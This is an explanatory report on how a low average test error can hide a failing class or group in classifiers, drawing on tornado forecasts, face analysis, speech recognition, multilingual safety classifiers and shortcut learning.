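# Average test error and worst-class error: how a good average hides a failing class, and how the failure is measured

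## Average error and the error on one class

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "benign" or "malignant" for a tissue sample. Developers usually judge a classifier on a test set, a collection of correctly labeled examples that were not used to build it. The most common summary of the result is the average error, the fraction of all examples, drawn as they occur in the population, that the classifier gets wrong. Accuracy, the figure in most published results, is one minus the average error.

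A low average error does not guarantee a low error on every class. A classifier can get 99% of all cases right and still misclassify nearly every member of one class, if that class is rare or one of many. A tester who cares about that class has to compute its error separately.

A class is the set of examples with the same correct label. A group is any named part of the population, such as a class, a demographic group, or a class combined with some attribute (for example, malignant tumours in patients over seventy). The share of a class or group is its fraction of the population. Class error is the fraction of a class that the classifier gets wrong, and group error is the same fraction for a group.

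### Counting the mistakes

An early dispute over average error concerned tornado forecasts. In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day in most weeks whether conditions in each of eighteen American districts favoured a tornado. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into four counts.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
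|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

A table like this, with the classifier's answers along one side and the correct labels along the other, is called a confusion matrix. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and each other cell counts one kind of mistake. The classifier here is a person, Finley, but the arithmetic is the same. He was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time, so his average error was 3.4%.

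The columns give the class errors. Tornadoes occurred on 51 occasions and Finley missed 23 of them, a class error of 45%. He raised 72 false alarms on the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, a class error of 2.6%. Recall is the fraction of a class that the classifier recognises, so class error is one minus recall. Recall for tornadoes was 28 of 51, or 55%. Precision, which comes from the rows, is the fraction of predictions of a class that are correct. Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 28 were correct, so precision was 28%.

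A classifier can have high precision on a class and still have high class error. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trains a small image classifier on cats, dogs, automobiles and trucks and tests it on 150 photographs of each. The classifier answers "truck" 18 times and is right 13 times, a precision of 72%. It misses the other 137 trucks, calling 103 of them automobiles, so its recall on trucks is 9% and its class error is 91%. Someone who checked only the photographs the classifier called trucks would think it fairly reliable on trucks.

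Recall also stays the same when a class becomes more or less common, as long as the classifier treats members of the class as before. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows this by multiplying all the counts for one true class by a constant, which preserves the proportions within that class but can change both precision and accuracy. If tornadoes had made up half of the 2,803 cases in Finley's table, with the same error rate on each class, recall on tornadoes would still have been 55%, but precision would have risen from 28% to 95% and average error from 3.4% to about 24%.

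### Average error as a weighted sum

The relation between average error and class error follows from counting. Suppose a test set has N examples, of which N₁ belong to class 1, N₂ to class 2 and so on, and the classifier makes M₁ mistakes on the first class, M₂ on the second and so on. The average error is (M₁ + M₂ + …) / N. Each piece of that sum splits into two factors:

M₁ / N = (N₁ / N) × (M₁ / N₁)

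The first factor is the share of class 1 and the second is its class error. Adding up over the classes gives

**average error = sum over all classes of (share × class error)**

For Finley's forecasts, the tornado class contributes 1.8% × 45.1%, or 0.82 percentage points, to the average error, and the other class contributes 98.2% × 2.6%, or 2.57 points. The total is 3.39%, and less than a quarter of it comes from the tornado class, despite that class's 45% error.

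Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, states the same identity in probabilities: the total risk is the sum over classes of each class's prior probability (its share) times its probability of misclassification, plus a penalty for cases where the classifier declines to answer. The identity also holds for any other set of groups that cover the population and do not overlap. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), which works with groups that pair a class with an attribute, notes that mistakes on common groups move the average more than mistakes on rare ones, so average accuracy can be high while accuracy on a minority group is low.

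How low? No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For any one class, share × class error is at most the average error, and dividing by the share gives a limit:

**class error ≤ average error / share**

A classifier with 1% average error on a test set of 10,000 examples makes 100 mistakes. A class with a 5% share of the test set has 500 members, so its error is at most 20%, which happens if all 100 mistakes fall on it. A class with a 0.5% share has only 50 members, and the classifier can get all of them wrong and still make 50 mistakes on other classes. Dividing the average error by the class's share gives 200% here, so the average sets no limit on the class's error. A classifier can fail on every member of a class whenever the class's share is no larger than the average error. To guarantee an error of 20% or less on the 0.5% class from the average alone, a developer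 would need an average error of 0.1% or less.

The limit also holds for overlapping groups, because every mistake in a group is also a mistake in the whole. It holds for unlabelled groups as well, though we can't count their mistakes directly.

This is only an upper limit, since mistakes could fall evenly on all classes, making every class's error equal to the average. In practice, they tend to fall more heavily on the rarer class. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), a study of decision trees on twenty-six data sets, found an average error of 41.4% on minority-class examples and 10.1% on majority-class examples. The minority class had the higher error in every data set.

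The weights in the sum are not always population shares. Some classifiers may decline to answer, and a tester may then count mistakes only among the answered cases. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) points out that this pooled error can be small even when the error is large on a class that contributes few decisions. Suppose there are two classes of 1,000 examples each. The classifier answers on 900 examples of the first class, with 9 mistakes, and on 20 examples of the second, with 10 mistakes. The pooled error is 19 out of 920, about 2%, even though half of the answers on the second class are wrong. The second class is half of the population but gets only about 2% of the weight, because it has only 20 of the 920 answers.

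### Three cases

Suppose first that 99% of cases belong to one class and the classifier always predicts that class. Its error is 0% on that class and 100% on the other, so its average error is 0.99 × 0% + 0.01 × 100% = 1%.

Finley's critics made this objection. Two months after the tornado results appeared, G. K. Gilbert observed in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time, better than Finley's 96.6%. As Murphy recounts, Gilbert found a "serious fallacy" in treating forecasts of the rare event and of the common one as equally difficult. The forecaster who misses all 51 tornadoes has a lower average error than Finley, who caught 28. The average can therefore not only make a classifier look better than it is, but also rank two classifiers in the wrong order for someone who needs the warnings.

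A test set with equal numbers of each class would fix this case, because the constant answer would then have an average error of 50%. But class errors can still differ when the classes are equally common. *Bounding the Worst-class Error* (Saito, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three equally common classes with errors of 10%, 10% and 40%. The average is (10% + 10% + 40%) / 3 = 20%, half the error on the third class. The same average would allow an error of up to 60% on one class if the classifier made no mistakes on the other two.

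Real classifiers show the same pattern. In *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, Lin, Wang and You (2025) prompted Llama-2-13B, an open language model from 2023, to sort texts into fourteen classes. Overall accuracy was 88%, but accuracy on the class "Nature" was 28%. If the fourteen classes are equally common, "Nature" accounts for about 5 of the 12 percentage points of average error, and the other thirteen classes have a mean error of 7.4%.

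The gap can widen as the number of classes grows. With 100 equally common classes, each has a share of 1%, so complete failure on one class adds 0.01 × 100%, or one percentage point, to the average error. If the classifier is perfect on the other 99, its average error is 1%, the same as that of the constant answer in the first case. The failing class adds so little because it is a small share of the whole, even though it is as common as every other class.

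In *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023) found a similar failure in CLIP, which classifies a picture by matching it against written descriptions of the classes. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, CLIP was right on 64.1% of images overall but on none of the images in ten of the classes. If each class has roughly the same number of images, those ten classes account for about one percentage point of the 36% average error. Better wording of the descriptions raised overall accuracy from about 64% to about 68%, but accuracy on the five worst classes stayed at zero.

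### Worst-class error and catastrophic failure

The simplest remedy is to report the largest class error, called the worst-class error, alongside the average. It is 45% for Finley, 40% in the example from Saito and colleagues, and 100% for CLIP. Other summaries, such as the mean error over the few worst classes, depend less on a single class.

The identity limits how far apart the two figures can be. Worst-class error is at least as large as average error, because a weighted mean never exceeds the largest of its values. By the limit above, it is at most the average error divided by the smallest share. If all classes are equally common, this upper limit is the average error multiplied by the number of classes. The average is therefore a tolerable guide to worst-class error when there are two such classes, since the worst can have at most twice the average error, but it is hardly a guide when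 there are a thousand.

In this report, a large worst-class error is "catastrophic" only if it is near or above the error rate from guessing and the class matters. Guessing uniformly at random among K classes gets a fraction 1 − 1/K of every class wrong, which is 50% with two classes, 75% with four, and 99.9% with a thousand. Birchfield's classifier has an average error of 49.7% on its four classes, well below the 75% from guessing, but its error on trucks is 91%, which is worse than guessing.

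Comparing the error on a class with the error from guessing is a rough test that can mislead, as Finley's forecasts show. Finley missed 45% of tornadoes, close to the 50% that a coin flip would miss. But a coin flip would also have raised a false alarm on half of the occasions without a tornado, while Finley did so on only 2.6% of them. If Finley had issued the same 100 warnings at random, only about two would have coincided with a tornado, but 28 did. The forecasts therefore had real skill, even though they missed almost half of the tornadoes. Class error measures the share of tornadoes missed, not the skill of the forecasts.

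The definition also requires that the class matters, which is a judgement about consequences and can't be read from a confusion matrix. An error can therefore be unacceptable well before it is catastrophic. Saito and colleagues illustrate their three error rates with a medical classifier that has 10% error on healthy and benign cases and 40% on malignant tumours. Random guessing among the three classes would give 67% error on each, so the classifier does much better than chance, but they rightly regard it as unfit for use.

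## Systems with a good average and a failing group

### Gender classification from photographs

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known measurement of a failing group in commercial software. In 2017 the researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as female or male. The test set was the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped types one to three as "lighter" and four to six as "darker".

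| | Share of test set | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, but its figures appear to be group errors. When weighted by each group's share, they add up to the overall error for Microsoft and IBM, and to 9.2% for Face++, slightly below the published 10.0%.

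An error of 34.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so it is not catastrophic in the sense defined above. It is still more than a hundred times IBM's error on lighter-skinned men, but that ratio is unreliable because 0.3% of about 385 men is a single mistake. The difference of 34 percentage points is a more reliable summary. There were about 270 darker-skinned women, so the sampling error on their figures is five or six points either way.

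Buolamwini and Gebru built this test set to include many darker-skinned women, who were rare in older test sets. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, these women made up 4.4% of the subjects and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. With the same group errors, the IJB-A shares would have given average errors of 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM. A buyer who saw those averages would have had little reason to look further. Even on the balanced portraits, Microsoft's average error of 6.3% would hardly have worried a buyer. IBM's 12.1% might have, but it would not have shown which faces the system got wrong most often.

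The vendors did not describe their training data, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the group was also rare in training. Poor photographs could also be a cause, because the African portraits tended to have lower resolution than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, whose resolution matched that of the European ones. On these portraits, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

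Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and error on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's error on this group had started at 20.8%, so it was now about 3% or lower, and its gap had nearly closed. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The second test used the same portraits as the first, so it doesn't measure how well the improvement carries over to other photographs.

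Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's error was 8.7% overall and 31.4% on darker-skinned women. The error of Kairos, a smaller firm, was 6.6% overall and 22.5% on darker-skinned women. Errors on darker-skinned women make up roughly three quarters of each company's mistakes, by the identity in the previous section.

### Face recognition

Recognising whose face is in a photograph is a different task. The main evidence on it comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. In a one-to-many search, an algorithm compares a photograph with a gallery of stored ones and returns any whose similarity score reaches a fixed threshold. It can miss a person who is in the gallery, or it can produce a false positive by returning somebody else when the person is not there. In its 2019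 report, NIST found that false-positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches often differed by a factor of less than 3.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes the current test. The gallery holds border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people in eight groups: women and men born in Eastern Europe, East Asia, South Asia and West Africa. NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which the records don't include. It searches the gallery with 858,098 higher-quality photographs of 654,431 people. One algorithm's false-positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times its rate for Eastern European women. Another algorithm's rate for every group is at most three times its rate for Eastern European women, so the task can be done without a very large gap.

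Rarity in the test can't explain the 200-fold difference, because East Asian women are the largest group in the gallery, with 94,115 people. Their number may raise the rate, since each additional person in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. The gallery holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. If false positives grow in proportion to those numbers, group size accounts for a factor of 3.4 and leaves a factor of about 60 unexplained. NIST also reports a 19-fold difference for West African women, the smallest group, with 10,675 people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results from the same programme, mentions under-representation in the training images as a possible cause, but the results do not include the make-up of each developer's training data.

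In NIST's one-to-one test, an algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person. For the false-positive results, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. Every algorithm therefore has the same average false-positive rate, so the average could not have revealed a failing group. The differences appear only when NIST splits the results by five regions, five age groups and two sexes.

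The gap between the worst group and the average is small for missed matches. In NIST's 2022 results, the worst group's miss rate was almost always less than twice the geometric mean over all groups, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*.

British police have used a search system whose false-positive rate differs widely between groups. Officers use it to compare an image of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, a government measurement institute, tested the system, and a press report in the AI Incident Database gives the results at a lower threshold setting. The false-positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. Among black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

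Those last two rates average to 5.5% only if women made up about 54% of the black subjects in the test. The overall average would depend heavily on who the police search for. If 90% of searches concerned white people, 6% Asian people and 4% black people, the error rates from the test would give an average false-positive rate of 0.5%, a twentieth of the rate for black women.

The public learned of the gap slowly. The ICO, the UK data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had meanwhile lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential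 suspects.

The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. That result is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect a difference that matters. In November 2026, police inspectors still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

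A low enough average can rule out a high error rate in a group. London's Metropolitan Police also uses a separate system to scan passers-by with live cameras. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of this system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and gives a false-positive rate of 0.0003%. Dividing that rate by a group's share of the scanned faces, as in the previous section, shows that a group making up 1% of them had a false-positive rate of at most 0.03%. All ten false alerts could still have been for people in that group, so the average doesn't rule out unequal rates.

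### Speech recognition by accent and dialect

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. This rate can exceed 100% if a system inserts many words, so it is not quite a group error. *TRIDENT* (2025) reports that an early study by Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found a mean word error rate of 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial systems.

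Newer systems have not reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings that the developers had not used in their own evaluations. In each set they compared a standard accent, either mainstream US or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The mean gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish against southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented against US English. Picking the worst of up to 22 accents after seeing the results inflates these gaps somewhat, but they are still large compared with the error on US English, which was often close to zero.

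The gap narrowed significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. A single release could also have a much higher error rate for one group than the release before it. On one set, the word error rate for speakers with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher for Meta's MMS than for the system released before it.

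Standard benchmarks could easily miss a change of that size, because the accents are rare in them. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports and found that only 12 addressed accent diversity at all. VoxPopuli, a collection that does include varied accents, has 29 hours of accented English among 1,800 transcribed hours. Those 29 hours would make up about 1.6% of an average over the whole collection, so a 65-point rise in their error would raise the average by about one point. Meta used this kind of pooled average to evaluate MMS on Common Voice, another large collection in which minority accents are a small part.

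A group's rarity in the training data probably matters as well. *TRIDENT* cites studies in which the large version of OpenAI's Whisper, as released, had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois. A smaller version had 30% after further training on the dialect, so a lack of suitable training data seems to have caused much of the original error.

The worst group varies by system, as *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) shows for English speakers in the Pacific Northwest of the United States.

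| Word error rate | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White speakers | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% |
| African American speakers | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% |
| ChicanX speakers | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% |
| Yakama speakers | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% |

A tester who compared only white and African American speakers would have found no gap in IBM's system and missed its 35% error on ChicanX speakers. A gap alone is also a poor basis for choosing a system. Amazon's 13% error on ChicanX speakers is nearly double its error on white speakers, but it is lower than any other system's error on any group.

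Differences between languages can be even larger. *Beyond Word Error Rate*, a November 2026 test of eleven dictation systems, found word error rates below 5% on several European sets and between 49% and 62% on Emirati Arabic. Outside its main English part, the test had 220 clips in eleven sets. If the sets were equal in size, each had about 20 clips, and Emirati Arabic was no rarer than the rest. An error of 55% on one set adds only five points to a plain mean over the eleven. Fourteen of the Emirati clips had an error above 30% in every system, so switching products would not have solved the problem. Some of the measured error may be spurious, though, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a correct transcript can differ from the reference.

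### Safety classifiers by language

Companies that offer chatbots often add a second model that reads the conversation and flags replies that break their rules. Developers have tested these safety classifiers mostly in English. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models as safety classifiers in English and ten African languages. They started from questions that African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts had written to provoke bad answers. Language models turned each question into a set of rules, a conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate produced the African-language versions.

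Abdullahi and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97 in English but 78 when both the rules and the conversation were in an African language. The larger version fell from 95 to 52. Even DeepSeek-3.1, which had the highest score in the African languages, fell from 98 to 81.

The average over the ten African languages also hides differences among them. When both the rules and the conversations were translated, the misclassification rate was 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. Each question produced one acceptable and one unacceptable conversation, so guessing would get about half wrong, and the Nyanja rate is therefore close to catastrophic in the sense used here.

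It is also the least certain figure, because the test set has only 39 examples in Nyanja, compared with 435 in Swahili and 2,449 in English. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 39 examples the uncertainty is about 16 percentage points either way. That is too much to rank Nyanja against Luganda, though the difference from Swahili is probably real. Mistranslation may account for part of the error. Native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages, and the rest relied on an automatic quality score.

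Nyanja made up 0.8% of the combined English and African test set, so a 44% error on it adds less than 0.4 points to the pooled average. The fifteen models had also seen no African-language examples of this kind in training.

Some developers now watch for this failure. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a newer safety classifier, uses the gap between English and multilingual scores as its main warning sign. It measures the gap on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 examples in 17 languages. The check can reveal a failure only in those languages, and Abdullahi and colleagues class the PolyGuard data as having no African language.

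A classifier can have a small gap and still work poorly. PolyGuard, a safety classifier built for many languages, scored 58 in English and 61 in the African languages, so it did no worse in the African languages but was weak in all of them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. People judged whether chatbots' replies were acceptable, and safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English. The difference varied with the type of harm, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

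## Why training for a low average can sacrifice a class

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its mean loss over the training examples. The loss on an example is a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The mean weights each class by its share of the training set, just as the average error does. If a class makes up 1% of the training set, a change that adds 50 units of loss to each of its examples and removes one unit from every other example still lowers the mean.

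Training for a low average can sacrifice a class for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 data sets, using more than 10,000 trained models, and found that existing methods improve results for the worst group under some causes but not others.

### Overlapping classes with unequal shares

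Suppose a classifier uses a single number, such as the result of a blood test. Healthy people's results follow a bell curve with mean 0, and patients' results follow one with mean 2. Both curves have a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and patients make up 1% of the population. The classifier predicts "ill" when the result is above a threshold t.

Lowering the threshold a little catches a few more patients and adds a few false alarms. The average error is lowest where the two effects balance. If φ is the height of the standard bell curve, that happens when

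0.99 × φ(t) = 0.01 × φ(t − 2)

The ratio φ(t − 2) / φ(t) equals e^(2t − 2), which reaches 99 at t = 1 + ln(99)/2, or about 3.30. The typical patient's result is 2, well below this threshold, so the classifier misses 90% of patients. Its average error is 0.95%, only slightly below the 1% error from calling everyone healthy.

| Share of patients | Best threshold | Error on healthy people | Error on patients | Average error |
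|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90.3% | 0.95% |

As patients become rarer, the average error falls while the error on patients rises. More training data would not help, because it would only locate the same threshold more exactly. The classifier also has the probabilities right. The typical patient has a result of 2, but only 7% of people with a result of exactly 2 are ill, so "healthy" is the better guess for them.

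A threshold of 1 gives an error of 15.9% on both classes but raises many more false alarms. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them ill, the threshold of 3.30 misses 90 patients and raises about 5 false alarms, while the threshold of 1 misses 16 patients and raises about 1,570. The lower threshold therefore adds about 21 false alarms for each additional patient it finds, and precision on "ill" falls from 67% to 5%. Yang and colleagues found a similar conflict on real data between accuracy on the worst group and precision on the worst class. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how harmful a missed patient is compared with a false alarm, and average error counts the two equally.

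Rarity raises the miss rate this much only because the curves overlap heavily. If the means were 4 apart instead of 2, the best threshold for a 1% share would miss 20% of patients, and the average error would be 0.28%.

### Overlapping classes with equal shares

Minimizing average error can also leave one class with a high error when all classes are equally common. For example, three equally common classes might follow bell curves with means −1, 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest average error comes from thresholds halfway between neighbouring means, at −0.5 and 0.5. For each outer class, the part of the curve past one threshold is misclassified, which gives an error of 30.9%. For the middle class, the parts past both thresholds are misclassified, so its error is 61.7%, not far below the 67% from guessing. The average error is 41.1%.

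Moving the thresholds out to about −0.80 and 0.80 gives every class an error of 42.2%. The worst-class error falls by 19.5 percentage points, while the average rises by only 1.1. In the blood-test example, equalising the errors raised the average by 15 points. Protecting a class can therefore raise the average error by a little or a lot, and we can't tell which from the original classifier's average error.

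The middle class does badly because it has two neighbours. The classes are already balanced, so collecting a balanced training set would change nothing.

### Few examples in a flexible model

Large neural networks can usually fit every training example, including the rare ones. Training error is then zero on every class, so no class's training error is being traded for another's. A rare class can still have a higher error than other classes on new data. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explain why with extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with the largest and smallest of many random draws.

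The argument concerns a linear classifier and training data that many different straight boundaries can separate. Training with the logistic loss, a standard method, converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest example on either side. When the input is a single number, this boundary lies midway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class, so those two examples alone determine it.

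The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.85 above. A common class has more examples, so it extends further towards a rare class than the rare class does towards it, even if both have the same shape.

Suppose the common class has mean −3.5 and 10,000 training examples, and the rare class has mean 3.5 and 100 examples. The highest example from the common class is then at about 0.35, and the lowest from the rare class is at about 1.0. The boundary falls midway between these two examples, at about 0.67, instead of at 0, halfway between the two means. On new data, this raises the error on the rare class from 0.023% to 0.23%, while the error on the common class is 0.0015%.

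If the developer discards all but 100 of the common examples, the examples of both classes extend equally far and the boundary returns to about 0. Discarding data can therefore help the rare class. Standard guarantees based on sample size cannot predict this benefit, because they get weaker as data are removed.

The effect depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class is spread uniformly over a fixed interval, the largest of 100 draws is already close to the upper end, and 9,900 more draws barely increase the maximum. The boundary then stays near the middle, and discarding data brings no benefit.

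This version of the argument explains the direction of the harm better than its size. Chaudhuri and colleagues calculate that the error on the rare class lies roughly between one divided by the number of common examples and one divided by the number of rare ones. With 100 rare examples, the error is at most about 1%, far from catastrophic. The shifted boundary is also nearly the best one for the average, which the balancing calculation used for the blood test would put at 0.66.

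Chaudhuri and colleagues extend the argument to groups within a class, where the boundary changes direction as well as position. Suppose each class contains a large group and a small group that differ in a second feature, unrelated to the definition of the class. Each group forms a cloud of points, and the large group's cloud extends further in every direction. If the difference in reach exceeds the distance between the centres of the two clouds, the large cloud covers the small one, and no example from the small group lies at the edge, where it could affect the boundary. Training then produces the same classifier as it would without the small group, and that classifier relies partly on the second feature.

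### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature is an input feature that predicts the right label for most examples but the wrong one for a minority. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds data set to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the background usually but not always predicts the type of bird.

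The resulting groups differ greatly in size. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. Its training set has 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men, according to *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026). In their third data set, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so there are few examples where a sentence with such a word follows from the other.

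Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks on each data set in the ordinary way, to reduce the mean loss.

| | Smallest group in training | Average error | Worst-group error | Worst-group error on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 2.7% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 5.2% | 58.9% | 0.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 17.5% | 34.3% | 0.1% |

The networks labelled almost every training example correctly, even in the worst group, but often failed on new members of that group. An error of 58.9% on a choice between two hair colours is worse than random guessing. In the bird task, errors on waterbirds on land account for only about half a percentage point of the 2.7% average error.

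Unavoidable overlap can't explain most of these errors. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network to reduce the worst group's loss, with a strong penalty on large weights. Worst-group error fell to 15.4% on Waterbirds and 13.3% on CelebA, while average error rose only to 3.4% and 6.5%. The images therefore contain enough information to classify most of these birds and people correctly, but ordinary training did not use it.

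Chaudhuri and colleagues also tried discarding data on Waterbirds and CelebA, retraining only the last layer of a network on equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group error fell from 37% to 12% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 17% on CelebA. The improvement was about as large when they reduced the network's 2,048 features to the four that accounted for most of the variation. Those features had tails, as the theory requires. The results are consistent with the theory but don't establish that it explains the improvement, because equal group sizes also make the shortcut useless for predicting the label, which could help even if the extreme-value argument is wrong.

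In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes on CelebA, weighting the examples so that each group counted equally. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on training data and 25.6% on test data. Large networks had no training error, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. With ordinary, unweighted training, worst-group error was high at every size.

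Their explanation is that training tends towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. They tested this on 3,000 artificial examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and the features that define the class were much noisier. A network that relies on the noisy features has to memorise every example that the noise would make it misclassify, while one that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the 10% where the shortcut is wrong. Memorising those examples removes the training error but doesn't help the network classify new examples from the same groups. Larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones on the worst group when the researchers made the groups equal in size or replaced the shortcut with noise. Both results support the explanation, at least for simple models on artificial data.

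### Shortcuts in newer models

The networks in those experiments were trained on the skewed data itself. Newer vision-language models learn from very large collections of images and text, and can answer questions without further training. Some of them still rely on background shortcuts. On Waterbirds, one version of CLIP had an average error of 24.7% and a worst-group error of 52.8%, according to *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026).

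The wording of the classes also matters. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. The models classified the birds better when they chose among the names of 200 species, which the researchers then sorted into the two classes, than when they chose between "waterbird" and "landbird". Each model represented the images the same way in both tests, so the difference came from the class names. Even with the species names, OpenAI's version of CLIP had an error of 28.1% in the worst group after skipping roughly the fifth of the images it was least confident about.

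Larger models can have lower worst-group error. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) compares images where the background or the person's gender suggests the correct label with images where it suggests the wrong one. On Waterbirds, the smallest of three Qwen2.5-VL models had an error of 7% when the background was helpful and 66% when it was misleading. The largest had errors of 2% and 25%. In the 2020 experiments, worst-group error rose with model size instead, but those networks were trained to fit the skewed data exactly. Size doesn't remove the problem altogether, as *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) also concludes.

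The results on CelebA are more encouraging. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL had an error below 4% on blond men, a group in which older classifiers often got more than half the images wrong. People also disagreed about the hair colour in many of the cases where the model disagreed with the label. For the largest model in the later Qwen2.5-VL series, *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* gives an error of 18% when gender was a misleading cue and 8% when it was a helpful one. Label noise may also explain part of that difference. Text models have also improved. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) finds much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3 than with BERT, the older model that Sagawa and colleagues used.

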